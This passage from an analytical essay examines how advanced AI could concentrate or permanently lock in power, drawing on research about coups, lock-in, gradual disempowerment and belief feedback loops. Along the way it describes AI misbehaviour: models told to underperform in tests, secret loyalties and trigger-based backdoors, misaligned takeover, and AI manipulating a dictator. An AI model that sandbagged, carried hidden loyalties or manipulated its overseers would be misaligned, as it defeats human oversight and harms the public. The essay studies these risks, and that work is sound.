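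Forethought accepts that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but expects attackers to try harder and perhaps sooner. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to keep weights away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the resources and motive for a serious attempt. Governments could provide or require strong security at several companies, though critics reply that overall protection would still be only as good as the security at the weakest company.

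### Who would control a single project

The main argument against a single project is that it could concentrate power in the people who run it. Forethought expects that a merged project would have no competitor with similar abilities and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would probably also have closer ties to the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five. Its leaders could hide a secret loyalty in its AI systems more easily, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find it. In a story from Forethought's later report on coups, the director of a merged US project passes such a loyalty on to the armed forces' AI systems, and no outside organisation has the technology to notice.

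As with misaligned models, having five projects instead of one creates more potential plotters but may make each attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose each project's leaders have a 2 per cent chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt would succeed half the time if there were only one project. The risk with one project is then 1 per cent. With five projects, five groups might try, so the risk is lower only if rivals cut each attempt's chance of success to below about 10 per cent. Rivals might do so if they had similar AI systems and used them to defend the government, but not if the plotters' systems were far ahead.

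Forethought also warns that power could still become concentrated inside each company even if there were several. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI systems replaced most researchers, a few executives might be the only people with access to the best models, and they could instruct a model to underperform in tests so that nobody outside the company knew what it could do. In its coup report, Forethought therefore considers the danger serious even with several equally capable companies, but significantly higher with a single project. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

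One compromise would let many companies adapt a single project's models and compete to sell them. This could lower prices and spread access to AI more widely, but hospitals, banks and ministries would still all depend on the same underlying model. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a government could end this arrangement, since the project could survive without it. Legal limits on the project would also be unreliable if its leaders became powerful enough to ignore them.

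Hadshar and Davidson think a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though they call the question "very unclear". Their view depends on thinking that merging projects would do little to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. Someone who thinks a merger would greatly reduce that danger could reasonably prefer it, because it matters much less who runs a project if they lose control of what they build. Hadshar and Davidson would rather people worked on making either arrangement safer than campaigned for a single project.

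## How control could be made permanent

A company's leaders or a misaligned model might seize power and later lose it, as the Nazi regime did after 12 years, though Hitler had promised it would last a thousand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. It counts people as permanently powerless only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and will never have a realistic way to recover it.

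### What lock-in means

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that AI could make power permanent. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a significant chance afterwards. Suppose five forms of world government each have a 20 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. If a coup raises the chance of one to 96 per cent and cuts the others to 1 per cent each, it has locked in the form of government. Human extinction also counts as a lock-in event under this definition.

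They are most concerned about global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others. It needn't last forever, but they mean at least millions of years.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. His definition leaves out a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but never will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition includes this dictator but, as they admit, doesn't distinguish a ruler's rash decision from the view of a society that has thought hard and is unlikely to change its mind.

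The philosopher William MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. *Here Are The Pathways* defines lock-in more simply, requiring only that some feature of the world stay stable for centuries or longer, but acknowledges that this definition is also vague.

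### Preserving a ruler's wishes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman divide their case into preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. They assume that AGI exists and can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, though it doesn't have to be more intelligent than people.

A ruler who wants to be obeyed for a million years first needs a durable record of what they want. Written instructions are a poor record because they don't cover questions that the writer didn't foresee. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, a ruler could store a mind instead. The ruler might spend months discussing difficult cases with an AI system until it reliably gave the right answers, and later generations could start it up and consult it.

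Computers can also repair damaged records by comparing copies. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of each binary digit, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong by the next check. If the computer adopts the majority value, the repair fails only when at least five copies are wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 80 million. More copies would reduce the chance further. Keeping them in different countries protects against an earthquake that destroys every copy in one building.

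Like the vote among three reviewers of hospital referrals, error correction works only if the errors are independent, but random hardware faults come much closer to being independent than AI models' mistakes do. Error correction also preserves any mistake in the original, so if the stored mind misunderstood the ruler about something, every copy will repeat that misunderstanding for a million years.

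### Keeping AI systems loyal

The regime also needs officials, soldiers and engineers who will carry out the recorded wishes. Human staff have their own ambitions and families, but developers might be able to build AI systems that pursue only the regime's goal, test them in thousands of simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably with a ruler's values, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would be easier for a regime without rivals than for today's AI companies. The regime could manage with AI of roughly human ability, and it could use very slow and expensive methods because no competitor would overtake it. The AI's values would also only need to be similar to the ruler's, since even an imperfect match might suit the ruler better than leaving decisions to future generations of people. Finnveden, Riedel and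 Shulman expect misaligned AI, rather than people, to end up in charge if developers keep building more capable systems without ever solving the alignment problem.

An AI system that is loyal at first might still change as it learns about the world, as people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime could limit this by taking a snapshot of a tested, perfectly loyal model and frequently replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. AI systems doing engineering work that requires long experience can't be reset every day, so copies with less exposure to new ideas could supervise them. For important decisions, the regime could give several fresh copies different summaries of the situation and compare their answers. If some argument repeatedly made its systems doubt the regime's principles, the regime could ban the argument, or even halt philosophy and technological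 progress altogether.

Tests can't catch every disloyal AI system. A system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of a certain very large number. Testers could never produce this signal because finding the factors is practically impossible, but the system could check them by multiplying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system closely whenever it receives a new kind of input, and using tools that reveal its reasoning.

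A regime that wants better AI must also make sure that each new generation of models is as loyal as the last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this problem for guarantees that American AI systems would never help the United States override other countries' sovereignty. Each system could refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. But steering even one system is difficult, and small risks accumulate. If each handover had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be about 37 per cent. The method would also involve making AI systems' goals hard to change, but researchers usually want to be able to change them in case something goes wrong.

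### Surviving disasters and enemies

The rest of the case assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Most natural disasters wouldn't threaten it. Ord estimated the chance that one would cause human extinction or unrecoverable collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. But an AI civilisation would be hardier than a human one, partly because human diseases wouldn't affect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, but data centres could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

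Human enemies would also have little power over the institution. A general strike would do no harm if machines grew the food and ran the power stations. To prevent a revolt, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers that could probably match a human brain's processing. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the bill would be only about $3 trillion a year after thirty years.

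Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might not need censorship, because its AI staff would stay loyal whatever the public believed. They are less sure about cyberattacks, since a hack that a decentralised world could withstand might cause trouble everywhere in a centralised one.

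### What is feasible and what is likely

These arguments are mostly about what someone could do with AGI, not what anyone will do. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they couldn't later change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that information could be preserved and disruption prevented, but less confident that AI systems would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every cause of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop developing. They think it more likely than not that a society could last trillions of years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

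There are some reasons to expect that people would try to make their control permanent. Many past rulers wanted lasting influence. Others might want to permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, or to protect a freedom they valued. If AI made society change very fast, leaders might need much more stable institutions just to keep their positions for a normal lifetime, and extending that stability further might then take little extra effort.

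Lock-in also becomes more likely over time if societies can enter a state that they can never leave. If the chance of entering one were 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 63 per cent after 1,000 years.

### AI-enforced constitutions

MacAskill thinks events in the lifetimes of people now alive are reasonably likely to have such lasting effects. He imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, designs every military and police robot to obey that AGI in disputes, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it periodically starts up the original to check that they are still faithful, as if Americans could still ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant by the US Constitution.

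The same technology could preserve a person's rule. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with versions of himself. But copies of a person might still fight over who was in charge, as copies of an AI system might. A regime might also not need to suppress its people, because it could design new generations, human or artificial, to approve of it.

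A global concentration of power would make these methods more effective by removing foreign competitors. It would also remove much of the pressure on a ruler to defend their views. A world dictator might still step down or change their views, so one person's victory wouldn't fully determine the future, but MacAskill thinks it would greatly affect it.

Lock-in could happen even if nobody took over the world. If defending territory became much easier than conquering it, several rival powers could each hold their share indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might give them a lasting one. Countries could also bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that the others' military AI would obey the treaty. In both cases, the long-run outcome would depend on how countries divided power at the start.

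### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapse every year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. As long as the yearly risk stays constant, a regime can't last for ever, however small the risk is.

MacAskill argues that rulers could keep reducing their risk of losing power. If the leaders of a world government could probably stay in power for ten years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to avoid falling back to Earth.

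Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first term and halves in each later one. The chance of never losing it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81,

so about 81 per cent of such regimes last for ever. Most of those that fall do so early. About 83 per cent survive the first three terms, which take 70 years, and only about another 2 per cent of the original regimes ever fall after that.

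A regime can last for ever only if its risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one term to the next. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent a term while the terms kept doubling in length, about 48 per cent of regimes would last 1,270 years and 17 per cent would last 1.3 million, but none would last for ever. A small risk that no precaution could remove would also eventually end every regime. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, a regime would have at most a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000.

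These probabilities are only illustrations, and MacAskill doesn't estimate how fast the risk would fall. But the example shows how a regime that lacks the technology for permanent rule when it takes power could still become permanent, if it survives long enough to develop it. Its aims can also grow. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a later blog post, MacAskill describes leaders who at first secure their own positions and only later fix particular laws or values. Society might therefore pass the point of no return before anyone had planned to lock anything in.

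### Why past regimes fell

History offers little evidence of such a falling risk. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a study of 324 pre-modern states over five millennia, which found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. A few states therefore lasted much longer than the rest, but even a level risk eventually ends every state. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then flat, and then rose as governments lost legitimacy.

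Getting rid of foreign rivals may not make control permanent either. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from within, and neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, yet all of them collapsed from within. In the model, populations grew until there were too few elite positions for the people who wanted them.

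Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that AGI could remove many of the causes of past collapses. An AI workforce would include no frustrated nobles, and loyal robot soldiers wouldn't stage a coup. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and no richer neighbours to make its officials lose faith, as the economist Bryan Caplan thinks happened in the Soviet Union. New inventions have often changed people's values, as the printing press did by helping to spread Protestantism, but an already dominant regime could stop an invention from giving its opponents an advantage.

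Rulers who didn't age would also avoid succession, which Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicated that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Stopping ageing might therefore add little by itself, and the argument that control could be permanent depends much more on whether AI systems stay loyal.

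The historical evidence is about governments that relied on human soldiers and officials, so it can't show that a government run by AI would fall. But it puts the burden of proof on those who say such a government would last.

### Whether a brittle system can last

The argument about dependence also seems to contradict itself, since it holds that society will rely on AI systems that can suddenly fail together and that such systems will keep a regime in power for a very long time. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson mentions both dangers. He calls global governance a single point of failure and thinks it could make the whole world more likely to destroy itself, and more likely to fall under an entrenched totalitarian regime.

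One possible resolution of the contradiction is that brittleness helps a group seize power and the group then removes it. A group that took over through a flaw in the army's software would know about the flaw and have a strong reason to repair it. With no competitors, it could also afford the spare data centres and idle computers that businesses prefer not to pay for.

The victor might want to keep part of the public's dependence. Sudden failures of the AI systems are dangerous to the victor, but a lack of alternatives is useful, because people then can't destroy the systems without starving.

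Repairs would take time, however. A new regime would inherit a chip industry that relies on one company for its most advanced lithography machines. If fighting had damaged the chip factories, the regime's AI workforce would shrink as chips wore out. If these weaknesses raised its chance of losing power in the first term from 10 to 50 per cent, and the risk then halved in each later term, about 29 per cent of such regimes would last for ever, compared with 81 per cent at the lower starting risk.

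Spare data centres protect a regime against fires, but not against a flaw in the model they all run. Resetting every system to the same loyal snapshot makes this problem worse, because every system then shares that snapshot's flaws. Suppose that each year the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that stops every copy and a 0.1 per cent chance of turning against the regime, and that either would end the regime. The regime then has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

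The regime could instead use three independent models, any of which could keep the state running, making a complete breakdown extremely unlikely. But if one disloyal model were enough to overthrow the regime, its yearly risk of falling would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years would fall to about 5 per cent. If the two loyal models could always stop and replace a disloyal one, the regime would almost certainly last. The ruler therefore has the same problem as a society deciding how many providers to have. Three models that one regime had trained for the same purpose would probably not be very independent.

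Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman favour a central authority to interpret the regime's goals, but note that it could be a single point of failure. They suggest using several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts. This would catch one interpreter's mistake but not a mistake that all of them shared.

Another difficulty, Hanson argues, is that complex systems tend to decay. Programmers add features and adapt software to new machines until its parts depend on one another in so many ways that every change is difficult. Eventually they discard it and write a new program. He thinks laws and firms become harder to change in similar ways. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he adds that cities, clubs and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly, so an institution that lasts forever won't necessarily keep its values.

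A regime could avoid some of this decay by restoring its original software. But that software would become less suited to the world as the world changed, unless the regime also prevented change. Preventing change would protect the regime from threatening new inventions, but also deprive it of inventions it might need in an emergency.

A ruler who relies on one AI system could also lose power to it. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to this than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it might only need to manipulate one person. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* draws on Harari's book *Nexus* to describe a related danger, that the surveillance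 system protecting an autocrat could turn against them.

Harari's argument gives rulers a reason not to hand everything to one model, but it isn't very reassuring for anyone else. If the model took over from the ruler, people would still be powerless, and the model might be better at staying in power. A shared fault that destroyed both the ruler and the model would give people another chance only if they could still feed themselves without either.

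### Whether the effects would wash out

Some philosophers doubt that anything people do now can predictably affect the very distant future, because later events will wash out its effects. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel uses this argument against longtermism, which he defines as the view that effects a billion or more years away should influence decisions today. An action makes a lasting difference only if it starts a chain of events that continues without later events breaking it or making the action irrelevant. If the chain had a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, the odds against it lasting a billion years would be a number with more than a million digits.

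He also considers what would follow if people could lock in good values within the next 10,000 years. If those values still had a 1 per cent chance of being undone every million years, they would have a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. The calculation is the same as for the regime with a 1 per cent yearly risk, with each year replaced by a million years.

MacAskill replies that the future may not stay as changeable as the past, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. If new technology ended most of the causes of change, the risk of losing what people had locked in might fall fast enough for the effects to persist. He expects this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. But he doesn't derive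 this figure from a detailed calculation, and nobody has observed the falling risk that permanence depends on.

Schwitzgebel doubts that people can judge such stories at all, and illustrates why with an invented argument for nuclear war, which he doesn't endorse. Suppose humanity faces a 2 per cent risk of extinction each century, which gives it about a 13.3 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. If a war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone but frightened the survivors into cutting the risk to 1.9 per cent a century, the chance of surviving that long would rise to 14.0 per cent. He argues from this that people can easily make up numbers that favour almost any action. The figures for lock-in escape velocity are open to the same criticism.

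Some people accept the wash-out objection but make an exception for human extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of a special case than they suppose. He puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation, if other mammals survived, at more than 50 per cent. An AI takeover would probably also leave a civilisation behind, run by AI. So anyone who thinks preventing a takeover matters in the very long run must believe that events this century can affect what kind of civilisation exists then, as well as whether one exists.

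A dictatorship that lasted several centuries would be a catastrophe even if it left no trace a billion years later, so the danger from dependence doesn't require effects that last that long. Schwitzgebel accepts that some present actions might have consequences that are still good or bad overall after a thousand years, and he supports work on the risks of AI for that reason.

### Stability that people might want

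A society might also want to make some things permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those that come about in ways people endorse, such as through democratic votes and moral reflection. Some stability may even be needed to stop a future dictator from locking in something worse.

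MacAskill thinks good arrangements could grow the same way bad ones do. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines the country leading in AI pausing development for a month to decide whether it needs a longer pause. Each short pause could lead to another, until people had thought as carefully as they needed to. A commenter replied that people who want faster progress might see this as a slippery slope to an indefinite pause, and so oppose even the first month.

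Hanson is more worried about who would enforce such a period of reflection. An authority strong enough to pause technology everywhere or stop nations from competing might also be strong enough to impose its own values permanently. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that competition might eventually make values converge anyway, but that central control would probably do so much faster.

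## How dependence could fix the future without a takeover

A society could lose control of its future without a coup or a rebellion by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials as well as votes, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems supplied the labour and generated most of the tax revenue, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want, and people would find it harder to make them do so.

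People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think that much of people's influence comes from being needed. They think this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Suppose a ministry decides to reject valid benefit claims from an unpopular minority. Today its officials might refuse or tell a newspaper. If a model processes the claims, the ministry only has to change the model's instructions, and unless the model refuses, nobody is in a position to object.

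Dependence could fix the future even if no AI system seeks power. Each organisation hands work over to AI because it gains by doing so, and those that hold back lose customers or wars to those that don't.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The economy therefore consists largely of people producing things for one another. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave most people unable to earn much from their labour, and they would have little to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

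Dependence could begin before the AI is good enough to do the work. If a hospital expects a model to read its scans in ten years, it has less reason to train radiologists now, and students have less reason to choose the profession. The resulting shortage of radiologists makes the model necessary. This shortage would add to the loss of skill among doctors who stop reading scans without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, an economy might grow tenfold while the income that people control only doubles, leaving them twice as rich but directing 20 per cent of the economy instead of all of it. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford food in an economy that looks rich.

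The closest existing parallel for the state is a country funded by oil. Its government needs little tax from its citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to behave more like the oil state. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can resist this pressure. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

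Elections could continue in such a state. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. The police might use AI to stop protests before they start.

Ideas have depended on people too. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually die out, because communities that held it would lose to communities that didn't. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a belief could flourish however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even another company's model could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it persisted partly because models can easily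 reproduce it.

### Why one institution might not correct another

People might use whichever institution still served them to repair the others, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence also runs the other way. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same.

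Attempts to fix these problems can also move them elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could spend again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If it regulated AI-made media to protect the public from manipulation, it would gain power over what the public heard. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help only if their opinions had not already been manipulated.

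These side effects are not inevitable. Many retired people already live mainly on state pensions without losing their political influence, although their countries still need workers.

### Whether everyone would lose power

Most critics accept that ordinary people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post of rough notes, argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital, though perhaps very few of them. Competition gives no reason to let an AI own property, since its owner can tell it to maximize profits and then keep them. And if developers have solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could warn the leaders of a few countries and AI companies that they were about to lose control. The critic guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an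 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that formal ownership and office may not bring real power. British customs officers still collect duties in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what they collect or how the government spends it. Government AI systems might similarly serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and rebels overthrew James II, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift. The objection is fair as history, but the monarchy still shows that a title can survive for centuries after its holders lose the power that came with it.

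One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system inherit everything afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. The critic thought this still required misalignment, because a ruler could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented the ruler's interests.

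Good advisers may not be enough if each one serves a different person. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author imagined neighbouring governments in an arms race, each with its own highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to commit to threats. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Nobody has evidence on this for AI systems that capable.

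The argument still lacks a plausible account of how the last powerful people would lose their power. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asked for a scenario in which AI systems end up with everything and shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians do not. Earlier in the same discussion, a co-author had written that serious disempowerment without a takeover was imaginable, but that one reason to study it was that it seemed to make a takeover more likely, as races between developers do. If that is right, gradual disempowerment also strengthens the case for worrying about a takeover.

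Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also act on what they expect. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers might organise against AI years before it could replace them.

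This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. But it shows how much depends on timing. A nurses' strike works only while the hospital needs nurses, so opposition that would succeed in the early years might achieve nothing twenty years later. The critic who wrote the blog post concludes from the slow pace that people can wait until they understand the problem better, which is reasonable only if they can still act by then.

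### Many providers or few

Most of this could happen even with a hundred AI providers of equal size. A bank that can replace its fraud team with a cheaper service will do so no matter who sells it, and more competition among providers would make the service even cheaper. Using several providers protects the bank against an outage but doesn't help the people it no longer employs.

Concentration among AI companies affects who gains bargaining power when AI replaces workers. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from the wages and spending of 30 million workers. If AI takes over their work, the government might raise those 80 units from five equal AI companies instead. No single worker could have hurt the government by leaving, but one of the five companies could take away 16 units, so ministers would have good reason to listen to it. With a hundred equal companies, each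 would account for only 0.8 units, and none could threaten much by itself. The workers would lose their bargaining power in both cases.

Having few providers might also make it easier to stop a gradual loss of human power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct the most convincing story in which everyone loses power. The story is set in a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting the models. To compete, people deploy AI systems that spend more than 99 per cent of the resources they control on their own worthless projects, and people adopt beliefs that justify this. So many people are involved that they can't agree to stop. The paper judges the story coherent but unlikely, partly because power would probably be more concentrated than in the story, which would make agreement easier.

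Having fewer providers might therefore reduce the risk that nobody stays in control but increase the risk that only a handful of people do. The two outcomes might differ little for a hospital worker with no shares and no bargaining power.

### A feedback loop between models and users

Dependence could also narrow what people believe. Providers train models partly on what users write and which answers they prefer, and the models' answers then influence users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. They call a belief locked in when it is dominant and very hard to dislodge, whether or not it affects the far future.

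The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose many users tell a model that a new tax will destroy jobs. The model learns this from them and repeats it back. Each user mistakes the answer for independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the model then learns from that extra confidence.

Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users who never talk to one another. The adviser gives each user's stated confidence a weight λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's a weight λ₂. Below a certain threshold, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth as evidence comes in. They do not when

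(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the left side is exactly 1, so each user gets back as much confidence as they put in. With both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, so confidence grows by 21 per cent on each round trip without any new evidence, and early opinions eventually outweigh everything users observe later.

The proof shows that the group will not settle on exactly the right answer, but its answer could still be close. If 100 people make independent early mistakes, most of these cancel out. A large error is more likely if many people start with the same mistake. The condition is harder to meet in a large population than it looks, because people and models tend to give each individual less weight as the group grows.

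This model gives one reason to care about the number of providers. If the 100 users split equally among five advisers that didn't learn from one another, and the weights stayed at 0.11, the left side would fall to 0.24 for each group, well below the threshold. But a provider with a fifth of the users might learn more from each of them. If each provider gave its users five times the weight, the figure would return to 1.21, and each of the five groups would be sure of something false.

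### The simulation and the usage data

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an internet debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. Each "person" then revised their view. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the average moved from around the middle to about 0.9 on whether people should remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier.

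Real people would probably have been harder to move. The simulated "people" were all the same model, had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside. Averaging alone would have left the group near the middle, so some of the movement to the extremes may have come from the model's leanings.

For evidence from real use, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

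Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, so there was no general decline. The results were more consistent for updates, when the website switched to a new version. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three updates with enough data to test. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure.

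Even if updates did cause the drop in variety, that would not establish the loop. A new version may be better at some jobs and so change what people use it for, without changing their beliefs. The messages also show only what people asked about, and somebody who asks a chatbot fewer questions about religion may be as devout as ever. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why variety dropped and call for randomised experiments.

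### Models that learn from one another's writing

Variety could also shrink inside the models, because they increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Each time this happens, rare facts and phrasings drop out and don't come back. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several models slows this loss. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

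A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it got worse quickly. Sixteen models started badly because each had too little data, though they later did almost as well as four. Four models had the best average performance over the ten rounds, for both types of model that Hodel and West tried.

The number four reflects the experiment's small, fixed supply of text, and a society with more data could train more models well. Hodel and West also added no new human writing after the start, whereas real providers keep collecting it. They recommend more models for particular fields and communities, but their experiment gave each copy a random portion of the same text, so it didn't test models that represent different worldviews. It does show that a group of models can preserve variety that a single model loses, and that dividing the data too finely leaves each model with too little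 text to train well.

Today's rival models may also offer less variety than one would expect from their number. The most relevant evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both get a question wrong, they usually choose the same wrong answer. But they used multiple-choice tests, and models could make the same mistakes on exams and still give varied advice about marriage or politics.

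### From less variety to lasting values

For a narrower range of model answers to narrow people's values permanently, their beliefs would have to narrow too, and stay narrow even when people met opposing evidence, changed provider or had children who disagreed with them. None of the experiments tested this. Providers replace their models every few months, so the opinions in the models' answers are among the easier parts of a society to change. That could help a provider correct a shared error, but it could also help spread a new one.

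A randomised trial could test the early steps. It would considerably support the hypothesis if people who used a model for a year came to agree with one another more than people who didn't, and still did so a year after they stopped. The support would be stronger if successive generations of models kept becoming less varied even as providers added new human writing, or if users of a popular model became slower than others to change their minds when the facts changed. Such results would show that the effect lasts for years, but they wouldn't show that it would last for centuries.

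The hypothesis would look much weaker if opinions diverged again soon after people switched models, or if surveys found stable moral disagreement in countries where nearly everyone used AI. A single set of values would also be unlikely to prevail through this loop if many people kept distinct views while using open-weight models that churches, trade unions or speakers of minority languages had tuned for themselves.

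However, tuning may not make these models very different underneath. A church and a trade union that start from the same base model could get opposite answers about strikes and still share assumptions that neither has noticed. Community models could also trap each group in its own loop, a risk that Qiu and colleagues raise for personalised models. Society would then keep its variety of beliefs, but the people in each group would become less able to correct their own.

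## Measures against dependence and their costs

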